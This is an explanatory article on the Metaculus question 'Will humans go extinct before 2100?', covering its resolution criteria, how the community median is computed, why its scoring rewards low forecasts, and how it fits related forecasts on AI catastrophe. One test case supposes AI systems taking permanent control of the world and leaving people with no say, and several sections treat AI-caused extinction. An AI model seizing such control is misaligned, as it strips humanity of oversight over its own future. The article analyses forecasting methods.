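# Metaculus's question on whether humans will go extinct before 2100

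## What the question asks and what the 1% means

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. Users give an event a probability, may revise it as often as they like while the question is open, and earn a score once the outcome is clear. Metaculus combines the forecasts on each question into a single figure, the community prediction. Unlike traders in a prediction market, users buy no shares and stake no money. *Less Noise, More Truth*, the company's account of its method, lists leaderboards, medals, tournament prizes and "a desire to be right" among forecasters' motives. It also reports that the community prediction reached the 99.5th percentile in a 2023 contest with thousands of entrants. Results like that help explain why people use Metaculus forecasts on subjects where good estimates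 are scarce.

The user jzima (2017) wrote Metaculus question 578, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* It opened on 12 November 2017 and closes to new forecasts on 2 January 2100. It is due to resolve the same day, meaning that Metaculus will declare the answer "yes" or "no". In mid-November 2025 the community prediction stood at 1%, with about 1,700 forecasters and 374 comments. People cite that figure as evidence that the danger to humanity is small. Whether it supports that conclusion depends partly on what would count as a "yes" and partly on how Metaculus combines the forecasts into one number.

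### The resolution criteria

Metaculus resolves a question using only its resolution criteria, and the background text is there to inform forecasters. The background text for question 578 cites an informal poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, where the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. It also includes a warning that such a conference attracts people who already think the risk is high.

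The criteria define humans as biological creatures who descend from people of about the year 2000 through a chain of live births from mothers, or who could mate with people of that time and produce viable offspring. They exclude AIs, "ems" (emulations, or computer simulations of human brains), and genetically engineered beings of a different species that grew up in artificial wombs.

The definition is broad because meeting either condition is enough. A child with ordinary genes who develops in an artificial womb would not continue an unbroken line of live births, but would count as human because they could still have children with a person of the year 2000. A heavily edited lineage that could no longer interbreed with people of the year 2000 would also count, as long as every generation came from a live birth.

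Under the last part of the criteria, any living human anywhere in the observable universe "(or multiverse)" makes the answer "no", provided that "the entities operating Metaculus" know of that person. The criteria set no minimum population, and they don't require survivors to be able to reproduce or to have any prospect of living another year. If a catastrophe in the 2090s left a handful of people who all died in 2101, question 578 would still resolve "no".

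### Four test cases

If a disaster killed everyone except 3,000 people in a bunker, the answer to Metaculus's question would be "no". The same disaster would have counted as extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise from 2022, which set its threshold at a population below 5,000. But if the bunker had lost all contact with the outside, and whoever or whatever then ran Metaculus had never heard of it, a literal reading of the condition about knowledge would give "yes" with 3,000 people still alive.

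The question also resolves "no" if everyone on Earth dies but at least one person survives in a colony elsewhere. The colonists' children would count as human under the criteria, wherever they were born.

If everyone had uploaded their minds to computers and no biological humans remained, question 578 would resolve "yes", because the criteria exclude emulated minds. The same holds if humanity had gradually given way to an engineered successor species that met neither condition. Some people would regard these outcomes as catastrophes and others would welcome them, but a forecaster who follows the wording has to count them toward the probability of extinction.

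If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left people alive but with no say over their own future, the answer would be "no". Many writers on the subject would call this an existential catastrophe, a term that covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would also count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction. Someone could consistently put extinction at 1% and existential catastrophe at 20%, and they would enter only the 1% on question 578.

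The 1% figure also covers every cause of extinction, from nuclear war and engineered pandemics to asteroids and AI. Quoting it as a forecast about AI in particular is therefore a mistake, although the probability of extinction from AI cannot coherently be higher than the total.

### Who could record a "yes"

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and if humans go extinct, there will be no human administrators left to resolve this one as "yes". The phrase "entities operating Metaculus" leaves some room for a successor, since an AI system might be maintaining the site in 2100, or the staff might have uploaded themselves along with everyone else. Without something like that, the question can only ever resolve as "no".

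Metaculus tells question writers that lopsided questions are acceptable if there is a clear way to resolve them in both directions, but that a question with no realistic way to resolve "no" is biased and creates bad incentives. Question 578 has the opposite fault, because it has no realistic way to resolve "yes". A "no" in January 2100 will also be weak evidence about whether 1% was a good forecast, since survivors would record the same "no" whether the risk had been 30% or one in a million. The effect on forecasters' incentives is a separate and serious problem.

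### How Metaculus computes the number

The community prediction is a weighted median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user and leaves out bots by default. It numbers the forecasts from 1 for the oldest to *N* for the newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. The community prediction is the value with half the total weight below it and half above.

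That formula heavily favours the newest forecasts. With 1,700 forecasters, the newest 55 or so carry half of the total weight, and the newest 180 carry about nine-tenths. By the company's rule of thumb, about √*N* forecasters have to enter or update a forecast to change the result substantially, which comes to 41 for question 578. The 1% therefore mostly reflects the views of the couple of hundred people who forecast most recently, rather than those of all 1,700.

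Automatic withdrawal should also remove old forecasts. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. Metaculus announced changes to the feature in June 2025. This removes forecasts quickly on a question open for a few months, but Question 578 is open for 82 years, so a forecast stands for about eight years and two months. Even one made on the opening day would have lasted until late January 2026. Until then, the weighting was almost the only thing that reduced the influence of old forecasts, apart from users who chose to withdraw or had set a shorter period.

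According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, forecasts on yes-or-no questions must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%. A person who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 100,000 therefore has to enter one in 1,000, a hundred times their real estimate. This limit would raise an average of the forecasts, but it has little effect on the median, because a very low forecast moved up to 0.1% stays on the same side of the middle.

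The median does not show how far apart the forecasters are. In January 2025, Metaculus' page for *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* showed 1% with a range of 0.1% to 8%. The site marks the 25th and 75th percentiles on its graphs for numerical questions. If this range follows the same convention, a quarter of the weighted forecasts were at the lowest value the site accepts, and another quarter were at 8% or higher. Some of the lowest forecasts probably reflect a sincere belief that extinction is nearly impossible. Others may come from users who have realized that if humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score their forecasts.

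On that reading of the range, the weighted mean must have been above 2%, more than twice the headline 1%. A quarter of the weight was at 8% or more, which contributes at least 2 percentage points, and the rest adds a little. The mean could have been far higher, because the range doesn't show how far above 8% the top quarter went.

A smaller Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, had 44 forecasters in January 2025, with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. Since half of the forecasts were at or below 1%, the other half must have averaged about 37%. The median alone doesn't show this split between people who dismissed the danger and people who thought it quite likely. Question 578 has many more forecasters and may not be split in the same way, but its median could still be 1% if it were.

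Whether the median or the mean is the better summary depends on what the reader wants from it. A few users who enter 99% for effect barely move the median, and Metaculus chose its method to be "fairly insensitive to outliers". But a reader who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean. The two are often close for an election, but they can be far apart for a very unlikely event on which people disagree by a factor of a hundred.

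Rounding hides a smaller amount, since a displayed 1% would ordinarily cover anything from 0.5% to just under 1.5%, a threefold range. But the site shows tenths for very low values, such as the 0.1% in the January range, so the unrounded figure is more likely to be near or slightly above 1% than near 0.5%.

### How the number has moved

Readings of question 578 lie scattered over several years. Some come from the question page and others from people who quoted it in passing.

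| Date of reading | Figure for question 578 | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, early | 1% | 682 forecasts |
| Undated, probably 2023 | 1.4% | not given |
| March 2024 | 2% | not given |
| January 2025 | 1% (range 0.1% to 8%) | 1,285 forecasters |
| July 2025 | 0.3% | not given |
| Undated, July 2025 or later | 0.5% | not given |
| October 2025 | 1% | about 1,800 forecasters |
| 15 November 2025 | 1% | about 1,700 forecasters |

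The 0.3% figure does not fit with the others. It comes from Dickens (2025), *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dickens does not say whether it is the community prediction or the "Metaculus Prediction", a second aggregate that weighted users by a more elaborate model until Metaculus retired it in November 2024. For a neighbouring set of questions, Dickens gives both, and the Metaculus Prediction is less than a third of the community prediction, so the 0.3% could be the Metaculus Prediction too. It could equally be the community prediction on a day when the latest visitors were unusually optimistic. The 0.5% figure makes this more plausible, because it does refer to the community prediction.

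Taken at face value, the readings range from 0.3% to 2%, a factor of almost seven, and all of that movement happened between March 2024 and July 2025. The shrinking time left before 2100 explains very little of it. About 82 years remained when the question opened in 2017 and about 74 in November 2025, so with a constant yearly risk, a forecast of 1% should have fallen only to about 0.9%. Changes of opinion about AI or nuclear war may account for part of the swing. But a few dozen forecasts carry half the weight, so a change in who visited the page could also have caused it, and the published number does not show which happened.

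A 1% chance of extinction before 2100 is about one in 7,400 per year, if the risk is spread evenly over the 74 years that remained in November 2025. At 0.3% it would be about one in 25,000 per year, and at 2% about one in 3,700. A quoted forecast needs the date it was read, and a move from 1% to 2%, or down to 0.5%, is within its usual variation.

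## Whether forecasters have a reason to answer truthfully

Outside its prize tournaments, Metaculus gives forecasters points rather than money, and it designed the points to reward honesty. When it introduced its present scores in November 2023, it listed being "mathematically proper" among its aims for them (*Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*). Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by entering the probability they believe. This depends on penalizing forecasters who give too low a probability to something that then happens, but if humans go extinct, no forecaster will be alive to receive the penalty.

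### The logarithmic score

All of Metaculus's scores are based on the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who puts 80% on an event scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, if it happens and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores zero, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

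Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports probability *p*. The score they should expect is

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

Raising *p* increases the first term at the rate *q*/*p* and decreases the second at the rate (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). These rates are equal only when *p* = *q*. The expected score rises until *p* reaches *q* and then falls, so the honest report gives the highest expected score.

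Simpler rules can lack this property. Metaculus gives the example of a rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the true outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the expected score under that rule is 0.72 for the honest answer of 17% and 0.80 for an answer of 5%. Under the logarithmic score, the honest answer has the higher expected score, −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the 5% answer.

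### A score that nobody collects

For question 578 the formula needs one more term. Let *w* be the value a forecaster places on a point if humanity has died out, relative to a point if humanity has survived. The forecaster now maximises

*qw* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

and the same calculation gives the best report as

*p* = *qw* / (*qw* + 1 − *q*).

The forecaster multiplies their true odds of extinction by *w*. The table gives the best report for three beliefs, given that Metaculus accepts no forecast below 0.1%.

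| Value of a point after extinction (*w*) | True belief 1% | True belief 10% | True belief 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Someone who cares only about the score they will live to see has a *w* of zero, and should enter 0.1% however likely they think extinction is. A forecast of 1% could come from an honest user who believes 1%, or from a user with a *w* of 0.1 who believes about 9%. Nobody knows what weights users apply, so the published figure can't be corrected for them.

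The distortion arises because users can collect a score under one outcome but not the other. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) asks when the last human will die in that case. Nobody will collect a score for any answer, so *w* applies equally to all of them and cancels out. Users therefore gain nothing on this question by shading their answers or by thinking hard about them.

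### What the gain is worth in points

Metaculus's Baseline score stretches the logarithmic score so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and complete confidence in the right answer would earn 100. For a user who believes that extinction has a 10% chance, the choices look like this:

| Forecast | Points if humanity survives | Points if it goes extinct | Expected points if both outcomes count |
|---|---|---|---|
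| 10% | +85 | −232 | +53 |
| 1% | +99 | −564 | +32 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −897 | about 0 |

Entering the minimum would lose this user 53 expected points if both outcomes counted, but it gains them 15 points if only survival counts. That gain is slightly less than the median Baseline score on a resolved yes-or-no question, which Metaculus put at +17 in November 2023. A user who believes the chance of extinction is 1% gains only 1.3 points by entering the minimum.

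These figures apply only if the forecast stays active for the question's whole lifetime, because Metaculus averages scores over time. By default, a forecast expires after a tenth of that lifetime, so a forecaster who never renews it would earn 1.5 points instead of 15.

The question page also lists a "spot scoring time" of 13 November 2017, the day after the question opened. A spot score uses only the forecast a user had standing at one moment, by default when Metaculus first reveals the community prediction. Metaculus can't calculate spot scores until the outcome is known, but forecasts made after the first day can't affect them. The ordinary time-averaged scores continue to count forecasts until 2100.

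### The dispute over incentives

In a comment on question 578 that they called "pseudo humorous", one Metaculus user recommended forecasting the lowest possible probability. The user reasoned that this forecast would earn the most points if humanity survived, and that nobody would care about the points if it didn't.

A participant in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about doing the most good with limited resources, took the joke more seriously. They warned that at least some forecasters seemed to act on such comments, or to be flippant about long-term questions for other reasons, and that readers should be especially careful about deferring to Metaculus on those questions. They also defended Metaculus on the grounds that it publishes its numbers and its users' comments, which makes its faults easy to see, while other sources may have larger faults that nobody notices.

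Another participant replied that the supposedly optimal strategy is very unlikely to benefit the forecaster. They estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will still exist in 2100, a 1% chance that a given user will be alive, and a 15% chance that a living user with a working Metaculus account would still care. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 1 in 10,000, which the participant thought even the slightest concern for accuracy should outweigh.

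The weighted formula supports this. Suppose a user values the accuracy of their forecast for its own sake, whether or not humanity survives, at a fraction *v* of how much they value points they are sure to enjoy. If they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of enjoying the points from survival, the effective weight on extinction is *v*/(*v* + 0.0001). A user who believes the chance of extinction is 10% should then enter 9.2% if *v* is one in a thousand, or 9.9% if *v* is one in a hundred.

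The estimate of 1 in 10,000 is rough. It treats the site's survival and the user's as independent, though some futures might make both more likely, and a user who was 15 in 2025 would be only 90 in 2100. But even if the chance of a reward were twenty times higher, it would be only 1 in 500. As its author acknowledged, the reply is weaker for questions about extinction in the next decade or two, when most users could expect to see their scores.

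It also leaves out the pleasure of outwitting the system, which a user can enjoy as soon as they enter the forecast. A very active Metaculus user wrote in another forum discussion that several of the people who joked about low forecasts were probably serious, because they cared more about feeling clever than about the effects of a bad forecast.

The more serious problem is that the argument that dishonesty gains a forecaster almost nothing also applies to careful work. Suppose a user's first guess is 1%, and a month of reading would move it to 10%. If scores counted whether or not humans went extinct, the better forecast would earn about 21 extra points in expectation. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving those points, the expected gain falls to 0.002. If humans survive, which is the only outcome where anyone will see the score, the change to 10% lowers it by 14 points.

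Even on ordinary questions, a proper score gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe, but it doesn't determine how much thought they put into it. *Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo criticized Metaculus's old points system for this. On many questions, that system gave users points even if they were as wrong as possible, which encouraged them to forecast on everything whether or not they had studied it. Metaculus has since replaced those points, but its current scores still offer almost no reward for effort on a question that resolves in 2100.

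In a comment under *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024), another Astral Codex Ten post, Metaculus wrote that it encourages forecasters to give their true beliefs where extinction and similar outcomes bias the incentives. The scoring system does nothing to enforce this request, but many users probably comply, since they forecast out of curiosity or public spirit.

Nobody has measured how many forecasters answer untruthfully, but untruthful answers have a limited effect on the median. If the January 2025 range of 0.1% to 8% marks the quartiles, about a quarter of the weight was at the 0.1% minimum. Suppose every forecast in that quarter was strategic and the rest were honest. The median of the honest forecasts would then lie five-eighths of the way up the full list, between the overall median of 1% and the upper quartile of 8%. It could therefore be several times higher than 1%, but not 20% or 30%.

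### Betting markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if event *E* occurs and costs *c* dollars, and a trader cares about the money only if humanity survives to spend it. The trader gains 1 − *c* if *E* happens and humanity survives, and loses *c* if *E* doesn't happen and humanity survives. They break even when

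*c* = P(*E* and survival) / P(survival) = P(*E* given survival).

For most events, the probability of *E* given survival is practically the same as the probability of *E*. The two differ when the event endangers humanity. If a great-power war has a 30% chance of happening, and humanity's chance of dying out before the contract settles is 20% with the war and 5% without it, a contract on the war is worth 26.5 cents rather than 30. When *E* is extinction, its probability given survival is zero, so traders should pay nothing for the contract, whether they are sure that humanity is doomed or sure that it's safe.

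Selling the extinction contract is also unattractive, so its price need not fall to zero. Betting against extinction means paying now for a dollar in 2100. At 3% interest, a dollar due in 74 years is worth about 11 cents today, so if the market pays no interest on stakes, even a trader certain of survival shouldn't pay more than that for it. The price of the extinction contract could therefore sit anywhere between zero and 89 cents without giving either side a profitable trade. A user of Manifold, a play-money market, observed that for this reason prices on its AI extinction questions behave more like opinion polls.

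Market prices can stay wrong even when settlement is close. *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* gives an example from the writer Jeremiah Johnson. After the media had called the 2020 US election for Joe Biden, prices on the betting site PredictIt still implied about a 9% chance of a Trump landslide, which was no longer possible. Fees, delays and limits on stakes gave traders little reason to correct the price.

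Metaculus has an advantage over markets on this question because its users don't tie up any money. Someone who believes that extinction has a 10% chance can just enter 10%. In a market, they would have to buy a contract that could never pay them, since it pays only if humans go extinct.

### Reciprocal scoring

Researchers have looked for ways to give forecasters a reward that doesn't depend on the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into two separate groups, and scoring each person on how closely they predict the other group's median. The organisers can pay prizes as soon as the forecasts are in, so extinction no longer cancels anybody's reward and the weight *w* no longer matters.

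The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to look for the truth. People who want to match one another's answers but can't communicate need an obvious answer to choose. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that the most accurate answer can be that obvious choice if everyone expects everyone else to aim for it.

Forecasters could also settle on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three give any one of these answers, none of them gains by changing. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that such modelling leads everyone to the same number, only 500 million remains stable. The second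 condition fails for extinction, since people who have studied the subject for years disagree widely.

In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on ten short-term questions about subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. The outcome group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, the reciprocal group competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts), and the control group entered a random prize draw. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The outcome and reciprocal groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both clearly beat the control group. A second measure, which used each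 person's whole range of estimates, gave the outcome group a slight advantage.

This is good evidence that people work as hard to match a respected panel's forecasts as to predict real outcomes. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the reciprocal group was trying to match forecasts that were tied to the facts. No group's forecasts about extinction have that tie.

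A second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

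The method can also reward conformity. A forecaster who believes 10% but expects the other group's median to be 1% does best by entering 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody will expect a biased median from people with strong records, but those records come from short-run questions. They also acknowledge that forecasters have a reason to ignore evidence the other group is unlikely to find, and they suggest larger teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Larger teams help with overlooked facts, but much less with an argument that everyone has read and most people reject.

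In the Covid-19 study, seven of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, with an average difference of about 15%. A difference that small would hardly matter to a forecast of 1%, but participants may have had less reason to misreport on Covid-19 than on a subject where they disagreed more.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring in 2022. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which advocates the method, says the gains in information may be small and extend only one to five years ahead.

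### Later judgements and other kinds of bet

Another approach is to let experts decide afterwards what the right forecast would have been. The creator of a Manifold market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences in 2100. The poll will ask what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. A forecaster who said 30% could then do well even though humanity survived, which is impossible on question 578. But traders still have to wait until 2100, and the experts will all live in a world where the disaster didn't happen. That outcome is more likely if the danger was low, so an honest panel will tend to give a lower figure than the evidence in 2023 justified.

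Forecasters could be scored sooner if they predicted opinion instead of the event. One suggestion on the Effective Altruism Forum is to ask, every five years, what probability people will give five years later. A rational forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so a chain of such questions, each scored after five years, could in principle reach to 2100. But forecasters would earn their points by predicting the next group's opinion, including the effects of that group's fashions and poor incentives.

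Bets can also work if the person who doubts the danger pays first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The person who fears extinction gets the money while it's still useful, and the doubter expects to make a profit.

Over a long period, though, the bet works like an ordinary loan with a slightly unusual interest rate. At 3% interest, a lender who thinks extinction before 2100 has a 1% chance should want at least $900 in 2100 for $100 lent today. A borrower who thinks the chance is 10% should be willing to promise up to $990. The difference is about 0.13 percentage points of interest a year, and any doubt about whether the borrower's heirs will pay matters far more.

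The economist Robin Hanson proposed trading tickets to refuges that could keep people alive through a global catastrophe. A ticket would be valuable in a catastrophe that made money worthless, so a rising price would suggest that people with something at stake expected trouble. But the price would also depend on how much buyers value their lives and how well they think the refuge would work. A catastrophe that someone survived in a refuge would not be extinction. The price would leave out the risk of a disaster that killed everyone, including the people in refuges, because a ticket offers no protection against it.

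### Questions that resolve sooner

Forecasters can also predict events that people will live to see and that would change the probability of extinction. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions about such events. They measured how much each answer should shift a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. Ordinary proper scoring rules work on these questions, and forecasters can learn from their mistakes.

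The link to extinction remains a matter of judgement. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes conditional pairs, in which users forecast one event twice, first assuming that another event happens and then that it doesn't. A pair could join a question about AI in 2030 to question 578. Metaculus would score the AI question in 2030, but it wouldn't score the extinction forecasts until 2100, and forecasters would have the same incentive to give low probabilities.

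The early questions also leave most of the disagreement unresolved. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that paired people worried about AI with sceptics. The median pair differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. One of the best questions the project found, due to resolve in 2030, should narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.

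## Whether the 1% fits Metaculus's other questions on extinction and AI

Although the outcome isn't known yet, the 1% can be compared with Metaculus's other forecasts. For example, extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from all causes. If two forecasts break a rule like this, at least one of them is wrong, whatever happens before 2100.

### The Ragnarök series

In October 2018 the Metaculus user Tamay began the Ragnarök series, which splits the risk of disaster into parts. Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) covers global catastrophes, defined as a fall in population of at least 10% within five years. Other questions are about whether AI, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen or something else will have caused such a catastrophe if one happens. A further set is about whether a catastrophe from each cause would lead to near extinction,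 defined as a fall of at least 95% within 25 years. At today's population, a 95% fall would leave about 400 million people.

About three years later Tamay, in *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, combined the answers. The risk of near extinction from one cause is

P(catastrophe) × P(this cause, given a catastrophe) × P(near extinction, given a catastrophe from this cause).

The probabilities for the causes add up to 3.67%, which is slightly too high because the sum counts a century with two near extinctions twice. If the causes are independent, the total is 3.64%. Even if they aren't, it can't be lower than 2.6%, the figure for the largest single cause, so double counting adds at most about one percentage point.

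Tamay used the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good track records. The main results in September 2023, also from the Metaculus Prediction, were as follows.

| Cause | Global catastrophe by 2100 | Near extinction by 2100 | Share of catastrophes that become near extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |
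| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% | 9% |

Forecasters thought AI about twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a global catastrophe, but more than 50 times as likely to cause near extinction. With nanotechnology included, the near-extinction figures add up to 3.66%.

In July 2025 Dickens used that total in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* to argue that Metaculus's forecasts seem to contradict each other, since question 578 then stood at 0.3%. A reader replied that near extinction and extinction are different events. The community predicted a 35% chance of a global catastrophe and a 10% chance that, if one happened, the population would fall by 95%. The reader multiplied these to get 3.5% for near extinction. Question 578 had moved to 0.5% by then, so the forecasts would agree if about 14% of near extinctions left nobody alive.

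With question 578 at 1%, that share would have to be 29%. Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below* (2021) covers almost exactly this point, with a threshold of 400 million people. It has stood at 30%, 29% and 22% in readings since December 2024, so the forecasts are quite consistent.

Dickens also gave a much higher figure of 12.16% for near extinction, based on community predictions. This fits a 1% chance of extinction only if 8% of near extinctions were complete extinctions. But Dickens's other figure, 3.66%, exactly matches the September 2023 total, so the 12.16% is probably about as old and shouldn't be compared with a 2025 reading of question 578.

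### From catastrophe to extinction by AI

The same method gives a figure for extinction from AI alone. These are the community predictions from October and November 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a global catastrophe by 2100? | 35% | 413 |
| If there is one, will AI cause it? | 27% | 433 |
| If AI causes one, will the population fall by 95% or more? | 30% | 309 |
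| If the population falls below 400 million, will extinction follow within 20 years? | 22% | 44 |

The product is 0.6%. That leaves 0.4 percentage points of the 1% for every other cause of extinction, so the forecasts are compatible.

The result depends heavily on the chance that an AI catastrophe kills nearly everyone. Using an older forecast of 75% would raise the product to 1.6%. Tamay's page for that question showed 68% in about October 2024 and 22% by August 2025. Metaculus had it at 26% in October, and Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) had it at 30% in November. With 300 forecasters, the newest 22 or so carry half the weight, which could explain much of the variation.

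The forecasts were less consistent in late 2024. The chance of a global catastrophe stood at 30%, and the chance that AI would be the cause if one happened stood at 37%. Multiplying these by the 68% gives a 7.5% chance of near extinction from AI. If 30% of near extinctions ended in complete extinction, the chance of extinction from AI alone would be 2.3%, more than twice the 1% that question 578 showed for all causes in January 2025. For that chance to stay within 1%, no more than 13% of near extinctions from AI could end in extinction before 2100.

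The questions also don't each start exactly where the previous one ends, so multiplying the four forecasts gives a slightly inflated result. If the population had grown to 10 billion before the disaster, a 95% fall would leave 500 million people, too many for the question about extinction. That question also allows 20 years for the last people to die, so it could resolve "yes" as late as 2120, while question 578 counts only extinctions before 2100.

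The 22% covers every cause, but it mostly describes AI, which accounts for about four-fifths of the near-extinction risk in these forecasts (2.8% out of 3.5%). The figure for AI alone might be higher, because an AI that had killed 95% of humanity might be more likely than a pandemic to kill the rest. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gives a biological catastrophe only a 7% chance of causing a 95% fall, compared with 30% for an AI catastrophe. But even if every extinction came from AI, the figure for AI would be only about 27%, which would raise the product from 0.6% to 0.8%.

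The fit with question 578 is weak evidence that 1% is right. When Metaculus' forecast on the question about extinction after a collapse was 29%, the range was 8% to 50%. Even with the chance of near extinction fixed at 3.5%, that range puts the chance of extinction anywhere from 0.3% to 1.8%. The overall chance of a catastrophe was just as uncertain, since Tamay's question on it had a range of 10% to 60% in August 2025.

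### A calculation that gave 3.6% by 2030

A commenter on Manifold combined a different set of Metaculus forecasts to estimate the chance of extinction by 2030:

- a 50% chance of "weak" artificial general intelligence (AGI), an early form of AI with broadly human abilities, by the start of 2027
- a 48% chance that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, follows within three years
- a 50% chance that the transition to superintelligence goes badly
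- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe cuts the population by 95%
- a 40% chance that extinction follows

The product is 3.6%, while question 578 stood at 1.4% at the time. Extinction by 2030 would also be extinction before 2100, so these two figures can't both be right.

The weak point is the step from a bad transition to mass death. Metaculus's question counted a transition as positive only if widely held moral ideals directed the future course of history, so a world under a dictator with superintelligent AI would not count even if nobody died. But the 75% applies only to AI catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. The calculation also needs a forecast of the chance that a bad transition kills that many people. If that chance were one in four, the result would be 0.9%. The question about extinction also allows 20 years after the collapse, which would run well past 2030.

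The commenter admitted that the questions didn't fit exactly, but thought that links between them made the true risk much higher than 3.6%. Some of these links do raise the risk. For instance, if weak AGI arrives early, superintelligence is probably more likely to follow quickly. But the result falls to 0.8% if the last two steps use the later forecasts of 30% and 22%, from November 2025, and the other values stay the same.

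### Questions that ask about AI directly

Two Metaculus questions avoid the multiplication. One is whether AI will cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus's forecast was 2% in October 2025, based on 76 forecasters. The question comes from the *Conditional Trees* project by McCaslin and colleagues. They counted AI as a cause if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without its substantial involvement in the year before. A nuclear war that AI helped to start could therefore count.

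Metaculus forecasts a 2% chance that AI alone will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people and a 1% chance of extinction from all causes. Both forecasts can be right, because a few thousand survivors would be enough for a "no" on question 578. They still look odd together, because if both are exact, at least half of these disasters would have to leave someone alive in 2100. Rounding could account for most of the gap, since 1.5% may appear as 2% and 1.4% as 1%.

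The other question is will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), which stood at 2% in October 2025 with 142 forecasters. It belongs to Metaculus's *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions mostly about futures in which AGI doesn't cause extinction.

This forecast is harder to reconcile with question 578. If AGI is almost certain to arrive by 2095, a 2% chance of extinction within five years of its arrival implies a chance of nearly 2% for extinction before 2100. Forecasters may have considered only cases where AGI arrives by the start of 2031, five years before the AGI question's scheduled resolution date of 1 January 2036. If they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then, the 2% would add one percentage point to the forecast on question 578. That would account for the whole 1%, leaving nothing for later AI, nuclear war or any other cause. By July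 2026 the forecast on the AGI question was 1%, with 168 forecasters, which removes most of the conflict.

### What the medians leave out

Forecasters disagree much more than these low figures suggest. In October 2024, when 70 people had forecast the question about extinction after AGI, the median was 1.0% and the mean was 13.2%, so the upper half of the forecasts must have averaged about 26%. Forecasts of a population below 5,000 showed a similar split, with a mean of 19.1%. An early reading of question 578 itself had a median of 1% and a mean of 8%, so the upper half of its forecasts averaged about 15%.

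Means aren't always higher than medians. When the question about AI killing 95% of humanity had a median of 68%, its mean was 60%, because a minority gave very low answers.

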